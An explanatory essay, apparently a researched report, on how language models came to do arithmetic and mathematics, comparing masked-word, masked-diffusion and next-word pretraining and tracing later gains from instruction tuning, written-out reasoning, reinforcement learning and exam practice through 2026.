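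A model could add by a rule and still make more errors with rare numbers than with common ones. Training offers more chances to place common numbers accurately on the helix, so rare numbers would more often be rotated from a slightly wrong starting angle. This could explain a gap of 16 points in addition. A gap of 73 points in multiplication is harder to explain this way and looks more like recall of familiar products.

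### What is left of "the model learned arithmetic"

These models do more than recall stored answers when they add. When Baeumel's team swapped the units neurons, Llama often answered 573, the solution to neither problem. A model that only looked up whole sums could not combine digits from two of them. Llama therefore calculates at least part of the answer, even though its developers gave it no separate training in arithmetic.

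But the method it has learned is unlike the column addition taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length and shares much of its knowledge with subtraction. In Llama 3 8B, the hundred neurons most closely tied to each digit overlapped by only 9 to 20% between addition and subtraction. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse on larger numbers, even within the range from 0 to 99. Most of the experiments that explain a large share of the behaviour used only problems the model had already answered correctly, so they are better evidence of how it gets answers right than of how often it does.

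Whether this counts as having learned arithmetic depends on the definition. Within a limited range, these models can work out sums they have probably never seen, with errors that depend on how large and how common the numbers are. They have no procedure that extends reliably to longer numbers in a single step, though writing out the working gives them more steps. GPT-3's drop in accuracy on longer sums fits this description. However, none of these studies examined GPT-3's internals, and the differences between Llama and Gemma are a reason not to assume that it added in the same way.

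## 2025 and 2026: hidden-word prediction in large models

Most of the well-known abilities of large language models first appeared in next-word models. Few masked-word models of comparable size existed, so it was hard to tell whether the abilities depended on the training task or only on scale. Later experiments have resolved this for some abilities by showing that masked-word models can also learn from examples in a prompt, answer exam questions and solve maths problems. But masked-word models have needed more computation than next-word models to predict text equally well, and one of the largest began as a next-word model.

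### A test that GPT-3 failed

GPT-3's developers suspected that the causal mask caused its failure on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They proposed training a bidirectional model of similar size. BERT-Large, which is bidirectional, scored 69.6% on the test after fine-tuning.

Chinchilla also failed the test when its prompt contained one solved example. But Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, which has the same one-directional design, later scored above chance. It did so only at 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10²⁴ training operations, about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The causal mask therefore doesn't make the task impossible, but it may make it harder, since BERT-Large scored above chance with about 1/1,600 of PaLM's parameters, although it also had labelled examples to learn from.

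### Getting masked-word models to follow a prompt

T5 could write text, but it was hard to control with prompts. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) tried to steer it without changing its parameters. They placed a "soft prompt", typically 100 extra vectors, in front of the input and trained only those vectors on labelled examples.

T5's pretraining suited this method badly. The model had trained only on text with gaps in it, and every answer it had learned to produce began with a gap marker. Only the smallest and largest of the five sizes of T5 worked well. The three in between often copied part of the input or produced nothing instead of a valid answer, and they scored 0% on many tasks. Lester and colleagues then continued T5's training with next-word prediction. Longer retraining generally helped more, up to 100,000 steps, a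 tenth as many as in the original pretraining.

The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, did well even without the retraining, so size could partly make up for the unsuitable pretraining task. Even the retrained models did far worse than GPT-3 models of similar size when given GPT-3's written prompts. Lester and colleagues suggest that the training data, the architecture or T5's shorter inputs may explain the gap.

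The comparisons in the T5 paper had favoured masked-word prediction, but they used small models and tested them after fine-tuning on each task. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparisons with models more than 20 times larger. They pretrained six models on 168 billion tokens each, combining different arrangements of attention with either next-word or masked-word prediction, and tested them on 30 sets of tasks without showing them solved examples.

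Straight after pretraining, the best model was the GPT-style one, with a causal mask throughout and next-word prediction. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on a mixture of other tasks written as prompts, the ranking reversed, and the best models were those that had learned by filling in hidden words and could attend to their whole input at once. UnifiedQA, the fine-tuned T5 that beat GPT-3 on MMLU, fits this result. A masked-word model may have learned as much from its text as a next-word model and still do badly on a prompt, because it was never trained to continue one.

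Wang and colleagues also took models trained on one exercise and trained them on the other. A masked-word model learned next-word prediction 1.6 times faster than a new network did, and a next-word model learned masked-word prediction 3.3 times faster. Much of what a network learns from either exercise is therefore useful for the other.

### In-context learning without next-word training

Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, generated text with DeBERTa without retraining it. DeBERTa is an improved version of BERT that came out a month after GPT-3, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Samuel put a mask token after the prompt, let the model fill it in, then added another mask token and repeated the process.

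DeBERTa's training texts always ended with a special token. When that token came right after the gap, the model tended to finish the sentence at once, often with a full stop. Samuel therefore put two more mask tokens between the gap and the end token, which left room for the text to continue. DeBERTa's training included gaps of up to three tokens, so it already covered three masks in a row.

Choosing between given answers was also awkward. A natural method, hiding each token of an answer in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the correct tokens, overrates long words. When only one token of "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" is hidden, the others make it almost certain, so the model gave that word a far higher probability than "super". Hiding the next two tokens as well reduced the problem.

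In-context learning doesn't require next-word training. With one solved example per task, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, close to the 68.9 scored by the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. Training DeBERTa took about 8×10²¹ operations, roughly a fortieth of the number used for GPT-3. DeBERTa's scores also rose steadily across the four sizes that Samuel tested, much as GPT-3's did.

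DeBERTa was much weaker than GPT-3 at answering questions from memory. Masked-word prediction could be the reason, but DeBERTa had also learned from only 78 gigabytes of text, repeated dozens of times, while GPT-3's training text was several times larger. Samuel tested language understanding, text completion, translation and question answering, but not arithmetic or programming, so the study doesn't show whether DeBERTa could do the kind of arithmetic GPT-3 did.

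A theoretical study supports the same conclusion for in-context learning. Suppose a training text contains ten pairs of numbers that all follow one rule. A next-word model predicts the second answer from the first pair, the third from the first two pairs, and so on, while a masked model predicts each answer from the other nine pairs. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved upper limits on the error of both kinds of model when they infer a new rule from a prompt. As the amount of training grows, the limits shrink at the same rate for both. These limits don't measure how well either model does in practice, but small networks that the researchers trained in the two ways performed about equally well on such problems.

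### Masked diffusion

DeBERTa could write, but it had no training in writing more than three tokens in a row. Masked diffusion gives a masked-word model that practice by varying how much of the text is missing. For each training text:

1. A program draws a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token with probability t, so the text may lose almost none of its tokens or almost all of them.
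3. The network, which has no causal mask, predicts every hidden token from the visible ones.
4. The program adds up the losses on the hidden tokens and divides the total by t.

The loss for one text is therefore

loss = (1/t) Σ −ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

With t = 0.3, the program hides about two of the seven tokens in "The square root of 4 is 2", perhaps "root" and "2". If the network gives these probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39 nats, for a total of 2.08. Dividing by 0.3 gives 6.9 nats, or about 1 nat per token. The division scales the loss on roughly 30% of the sentence up to an estimate for the whole sentence, so texts count equally regardless of how many gaps they have.

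BERT's program always picked 15% of the tokens, while masked diffusion hides half of them on average. More importantly, masked diffusion sometimes hides nearly all of them, so the network has to predict words with little or no context, as it must when it starts generating text.

To generate an answer, a program places a row of mask tokens after the prompt. The network predicts all of them at once, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and leaves the other positions masked. The network then runs again with the new words in place, and the process repeats until no masks remain. If the question is "What is the square root of 4?", the model could fill in "2" first and the rest of the sentence afterwards.

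The method's main attraction is speed, because it can fill several gaps in one pass instead of writing one token at a time. But the program chooses those tokens independently. If two adjacent gaps could equally well hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling both at once produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Filling one gap per pass avoids such mistakes but loses the speed advantage.

It is also harder to measure how well such a model predicts text. A next-word model builds a sentence in one order, so the sentence's probability is a single product of word probabilities. A masked diffusion model could fill seven gaps one by one in 5,040 different orders, and with more gaps there are soon too many orders to add up. Researchers have normally used the training loss instead, which gives only an upper limit on the true loss and assumes that the model fills gaps in a random order.

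*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the exact loss. Most programs that generate text with these models follow a fixed rule, such as always filling whichever gap has the most confident prediction. For any given text, such a rule can fill the gaps in only one order. Turok and colleagues replay that order with the correct tokens and add up their log probabilities.

The change also affects multiple-choice scores when a program picks the answer with the highest estimated probability. LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, rose from 55.4% to 65.1% on reading questions from a law school entrance exam once the researchers used exact probabilities and filled the gaps from left to right. Its average over six tests rose from 54.3% to 58.5%, with no change to the model.

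### LLaDA and Llama 3

LLaDA, released in early 2025, has 8 billion parameters, as many as the smallest Llama 3, a next-word model from Meta. Its developers reported about 66% on MMLU before any chat training, level with Llama 3's 65%. It scored about 70% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with about 50% for Llama 3, and nearly twice Llama 3's score on the harder MATH problems. Masked-word prediction can therefore produce a model that passes exams and solves maths problems without any next-word training.

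The comparison between the two models is not controlled, however. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. LLaDA's training text is not public, and it may have contained more maths or more text resembling exam questions than Llama 3's. By 2025 developers were also choosing training text with such tests in mind. LLaDA's scores are therefore evidence of what masked-word prediction can teach a model, but they are not evidence that abilities appeared without anyone planning for them.

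LLaDA also predicts ordinary text worse than Llama 3, even by the exact measure. Turok and colleagues report a perplexity of 14.5 on Wikipedia articles, against 7.9 for Llama 3, and 78.9 on news, against 41.3. Among next-word models trained on the same text, test scores had closely followed the loss. LLaDA and Llama 3 differ in both training text and training task, and LLaDA did better at mathematics despite predicting text less well.

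LLaDA 2.0 followed at the end of 2025. It has 100 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Its developers took an already trained next-word model and continued its training with masked diffusion. LLaDA 2.0 shows that the method can run at that size, but not that masked-word prediction alone would have produced the same abilities, since the model may have learned them in its earlier training.

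Starting from a trained model can greatly shorten training. In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 into a masked diffusion model, which reached a perplexity below 50 after 8,000 steps. An earlier diffusion model that started from random parameters needed about 350,000 steps, but it was also smaller, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. The conversion worked better when the prompt kept its causal mask and only the text to be filled in could attend in both directions.

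Even so, the converted model did not catch up with the original GPT-2. Yao and colleagues trained the original on the same additional text with the same amount of computation, keeping its original training task. It reached a perplexity of 18.9, compared with 28.7 for the converted model. The gap shrank from 14.1 points for the smallest pair of models to 2.0 for a pair with nearly 800 million parameters. The researchers had no such comparison for their largest model, so they did not predict whether the gap would disappear.

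### Equal data and equal compute

Comparisons that use the same training text better isolate the effect of the exercise itself. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained many model sizes at each of five compute budgets, as the Chinchilla team had done. The loss fell along a similar curve for both exercises, but masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute as next-word prediction to reach the same loss. The usual masked-diffusion training loss includes a division by t, which makes training unsteady because a text with very few gaps occasionally gets a very large weight. When the researchers left out this division, the factor fell to 14.

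These figures use the upper limit on the loss, not the exact loss. Turok and colleagues rescored an earlier set of models trained at the same budgets. At 10²⁰ operations, the best next-word model had a loss of 2.44 nats, and the best masked diffusion model had 2.90 by the usual upper limit and 2.83 by the exact measure. This small correction reduces the compute factor from 16 to 9 because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

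Next-word prediction is therefore much more efficient at these budgets. A likely reason is that a masked diffusion model has to learn to predict words in every order, although it uses only one order to write any given text. But the largest budget was about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so the same factor may not hold for large models.

Sahoo and colleagues then trained larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters each, on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. One of them, Duo, uses a related exercise in which the program replaces words with random ones instead of hiding them. Nothing in the input marks which words are wrong, and the network can change any of them repeatedly.

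| Test, % correct | Guessing | Next word | Masked diffusion | Duo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 24.7 | 72.7 | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 50.4 | 71.9 | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 51.6 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| School reading exams (RACE) | 24.2 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K), after fine-tuning | – | 62.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 |

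The next-word model scored highest on all four tests that needed no fine-tuning, beating masked diffusion by 22 points on the science questions. Scoring by the upper limit may have lowered the other models' results by a few points, but Turok's corrections for LLaDA were all under ten points.

Duo scored highest on the maths problems, even though it predicts text worse than both of the other models and would need about 23 times the compute of a next-word model to match its loss. This is the second case in which a worse loss went with better maths. However, Duo led by only 2.9 points, and with 1,319 test problems the standard error of the difference between two models is nearly 2 points. All the models had also been trained on 385,000 similar problems, many of them written by GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of what they learned from pretraining alone. Nor is it evidence for masked-word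 prediction, because Duo does not hide words. The masked diffusion model, which does, scored lower than the next-word model.

Sahoo and colleagues had all the models generate their maths answers from left to right, one token at a time. They note that filling in the most confident prediction first tends to produce roughly the same order. The freedom to write in any order may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for worked solutions.

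Masked diffusion may have an advantage when text is scarce. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both kinds of model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, going through them six to seven times. The next-word model predicted new stories best after 14,000 steps and then got slightly worse, a sign that it had begun to memorise. The masked diffusion model learned more slowly but was still improving when training ended at 20,000 steps. Hiding different words each time gives the model a new exercise from the same text, which could also be why DeBERTa could use its text dozens of times. The evidence is tentative, because each model was trained only once and the masked one had about 30% more parameters.

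### What became of BERT-style models

Developers still use BERT-style encoders for tasks that do not involve writing text, such as classifying documents, finding names and searching. These encoders were usually trained by masked-word prediction, but next-word models converted into encoders had begun to beat them on some of these tasks. The converted models were also much larger and had been trained on more text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, removed these differences by training 38 models, with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text. They then fine-tuned the models in more than 15,000 runs, always letting them read in both directions.

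Masked-word training generally gave better results, especially for answering questions about a passage, where BERT had also gained most from reading in both directions. Next-word training did as well or better for labelling individual words, such as names. Networks also learned more from it early in training, probably because every token counts toward the loss, but this advantage faded on most tasks.

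With a fixed amount of computation, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got the best results by training models first on next-word prediction and then on masked words. Models that spent the first quarter of their training on next-word prediction consistently beat models trained only on masked words. When the researchers had finished models of both kinds and some computation left, giving masked-word training to the next-word model also worked better than continuing to train the masked-word model.

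Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* that a period of next-word prediction helps even in the middle of an encoder's training. They adapted ModernBERT, a recent encoder, and its French counterpart to medical text. One copy of each model filled in masked words throughout, while another switched to next-word prediction with a causal mask, then returned to masked words for a tenth as long. With the same text and computation, the detour raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 in English. The English model had probably seen medical text before, which would have left it less to learn.

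The finished encoder never predicts a next word, so it is not obvious why the benefit of the detour into next-word training should last. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the networks layer by layer and found that the detour had changed the first eight layers most, and that later masked-word training did not undo the change. The benefit disappeared when they kept those eight layers fixed during the detour, but remained when they fixed seven middle layers instead.

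Switching a trained model to a different exercise does not always work. Touchent and de la Clergerie cite a 2025 study by Weller and colleagues, who trained matching pairs of encoders and next-word models. They then continued training each model on the other's exercise. After 50 billion more tokens, the next-word models that had switched to filling in masked words had not caught up with the encoders.

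## By 2026: abilities found by accident are trained for on purpose

GPT-3 turned out to be able to write short programs, and within about a year OpenAI had trained Codex on code. Developers then worked to improve the other abilities that had appeared by accident, such as arithmetic and answering exam questions. They used fine-tuning, chosen pretraining text and eventually a different kind of training.

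### Instructions and written-out working

A model trained only to continue text may respond to a request by writing more requests, because lists of requests are common on the web. In instruction fine-tuning, developers correct this by turning existing data sets into instructions paired with good responses, then training the model further to predict the responses. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., 2022) applied this method to Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, using about 1,800 tasks. The model's average score on tasks left out of this training rose by 9.4 points, and the fine-tuning used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining.

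Writing out the working helped most with arithmetic. In the eight-digit addition experiment of 2021, models had needed fine-tuning to write down their steps on a "scratchpad". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) got a similar effect without further training, using prompts that contained eight solved word problems, each with a few sentences of working. PaLM solved 17.9% of GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, when the examples showed only answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working.

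The network computes each token with a fixed number of layers. To answer 27 × 14 immediately, it has to do the whole multiplication in one pass. If it first writes that 27 × 10 is 270 and 27 × 4 is 108, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them.

Researchers found the ability to reason in writing in models that had already been trained, and developers then trained for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in his November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 was good enough at written-out reasoning for the company to start developing it deliberately. This led to "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer.

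### More mathematics in the training text

Google made Minerva, the model that exceeded the 2021 forecasts on competition maths, by continuing PaLM's pretraining on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The developers kept the formulas, which ordinary cleaning programs often remove. For the largest model, this extra training used 26 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used to train PaLM, and raised its score on the MATH problems from 8.8% to 33.6%. The record of 50.3% came from generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

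### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In pretraining, a model learns to match text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts at a problem, and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The method needs problems that a program can mark, such as maths questions with a known answer or programming tasks with unit tests. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one round goes as follows:

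1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, each with working and a final answer.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward r with the others in the group. The result is the attempt's advantage: A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Gradient descent makes every token in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too fast.

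Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on a model that already succeeds some of the time. It also gives a right answer full reward even when the reasoning behind it is faulty.

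DeepSeek applied this directly to a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning in between. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's attempts also became much longer, a by-product of the training that nobody had asked for.

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas called the success of reinforcement learning the biggest change of the past year. He considered it conclusively shown only in mathematics and competitive programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers were soon using it to train other abilities on purpose. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes companies that build practice environments for using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. It also quotes an estimate that developers have spent billions of dollars on experts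 who write questions and worked answers aimed at particular skills.

### Practising for the exam

Developers also prepared models for the types of task used in tests, by adding multiple-choice questions to the training text or picking the mixture of text that gave the best MMLU score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which a developer leaks the test questions themselves into the training text. Developers' reports began to mention this kind of preparation in late 2023.

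The researchers took 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them by whether their training came before or after November 2023. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

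Next they trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

Other experiments suggest that much of the MMLU gap came from the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, newer models had no significant lead when the program compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead nearly disappeared. The newer models had improved at multiple choice, but not necessarily at the subjects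 tested. Leaked questions are a poor explanation, since the ARC and HellaSwag questions were the same in both formats.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and format during pretraining. Facts became available for completing sentences after about 70,000 training steps, but for answering multiple-choice questions only after about 99,000.

Fine-tuning also shifted the point at which an ability seems to emerge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU after different amounts of fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute.

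| Practice questions | Compute at which MMLU scores start to rise | Fit of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3×10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6×10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1×10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6×10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell about 23-fold with no change in scoring. Without practice, MMLU performance still rose sharply under the continuous Brier score, so the scoring method alone did not explain the rise. Small models failed partly because they could not handle the format, as UnifiedQA's result had suggested in 2020.

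I think the MMLU result is stronger than the GSM8K one. Training on a hundred thousand questions from other exams can teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, but probably little law or medicine. Six hundred thousand worked maths solutions can teach maths itself, so equal scores after that training are compatible with the newer models having been better at maths beforehand, for whatever reason. The researchers also could not inspect most newer models' training text, so they inferred earlier training on the tasks from how little further training helped. The threshold moved but did not disappear.

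The sample also stops before the reasoning models, so it cannot show how much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 came from practice.

### How much of the later progress was scale?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from everything else. Single tests are of little use for this because they soon become too easy, as MMLU did. The researchers instead combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen so that

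score ≈ σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. Models that took several tests link the easy ones to the hard ones. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

They then assumed that C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b measures how good the methods are. Within a family of models that share a recipe, only F changes, so the family's scores reveal k. Three LLaMA families gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

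e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year in total, and by this estimate better methods accounted for a little over half of that. But the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which LLaMA family k is taken from. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for an even higher figure, but a reply attributes the result mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute.

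"Methods" here includes better training text and reinforcement learning as well as changes to the network. It would also include exam practice, since a model that has practised for a test scores higher for the same compute. Some of the sixfold gain may therefore come from exam practice, whose effect Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed.

Methods and scale are also not fully separable. The estimate assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every size, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical counterexample in which a new design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The transformer seems to be a real one. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over recurrent networks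 grows with scale.

In late 2026, Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also concluded that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his conclusion and a statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute but only 40 times that of PaLM, which dates from 2022.

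Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and the generation of training data use a great deal of it, which is not counted in the total for a single training run. Anthropic has not published a breakdown that would let outsiders check how much each factor contributed.

### What happens after pretraining

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index based on Ho's method. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within the same company.

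| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Du and colleagues had found that models pretrained on the same text have similar abilities at the same loss, but that finding applied to models before any further training.

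In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's curve as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Signs of this had appeared by December 2024, when Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that three leading developers were disappointed with their latest large training runs, though another publication disputed this for Anthropic. Pretraining then began to improve again. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

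The timing of faster progress is also weak evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that this speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. But AI agents had also begun to help with the research, which makes it harder to infer the cause from the timing.

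### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Pachocki's essay argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. If so, even reasoning models get most of their abilities from text prediction.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A pretrained model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200. The reinforcement-trained models did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts, the pretrained models they came from caught up and often solved more of the problems. Training had made good solutions more frequent, but the pretrained models could already produce them. One weakness of the test is that a model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the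 right answer by bad reasoning.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gained 21 points on a set of MATH problems after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points after training with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so they seem to have strengthened a habit the model already had, such as writing out its working as code. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards, so results from Qwen alone are a poor guide to reinforcement learning in general.

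Experiments with longer or more carefully designed training suggest the opposite. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used invented text operations, which could not have been in the pretraining data. Models first learned single operations, then practised combining two through reinforcement learning. Afterwards they could combine more than two. Fine-tuning on solved examples of the same combinations did not have this effect.

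A December 2025 study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, partly reconciles these results. It used small models whose training data was fully controlled. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do only if the practice problems were hard but not out of reach, and it carried a skill into a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. This is expected from the reward calculation, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

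Evidence from the largest models in 2026 is less controlled. The table above shows how much can change at a fixed loss, but a large gain in score could come from drawing out an existing ability or from creating a new one. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts that models can do more tasks without written working as loss falls. Text prediction therefore still appears to produce some reasoning ability by itself, even though most of the deliberate effort goes into written reasoning.

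Part of the dispute is about words. A pretrained model gives every text some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense it can already write any proof. It is more useful to compare how many attempts the model needs before and after reinforcement learning. If training cuts the number from 200 to two, "drawing out" seems a fair description. If the model would previously have needed more attempts than anyone could ever run, I would call the ability new, even when the model assembled it from skills it already had.

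### Arithmetic, code and mathematics in late 2026

Short sums are now too easy to test these models, which can solve longer ones by writing out the working or running a program. Coding tests have moved from short functions to whole tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed human programmers on a range of tasks. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, could complete tasks that take them about three hours. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

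Mathematics has changed the most. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and that they began producing groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a pretrained model with a loss of about 0.76. The best-known result in the field concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a proof with Claude and released it on November 20. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with separate computer checks in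 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Results like these don't show what pretraining can do alone, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the models write out long working. A model can also use a proof checker to find which steps fail. People helped too, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. OpenAI's experience suggests that better pretraining also helped. But the two companies' published curves measure how well each pretrained model predicts text, not how many of these problems it could have solved before the later training.
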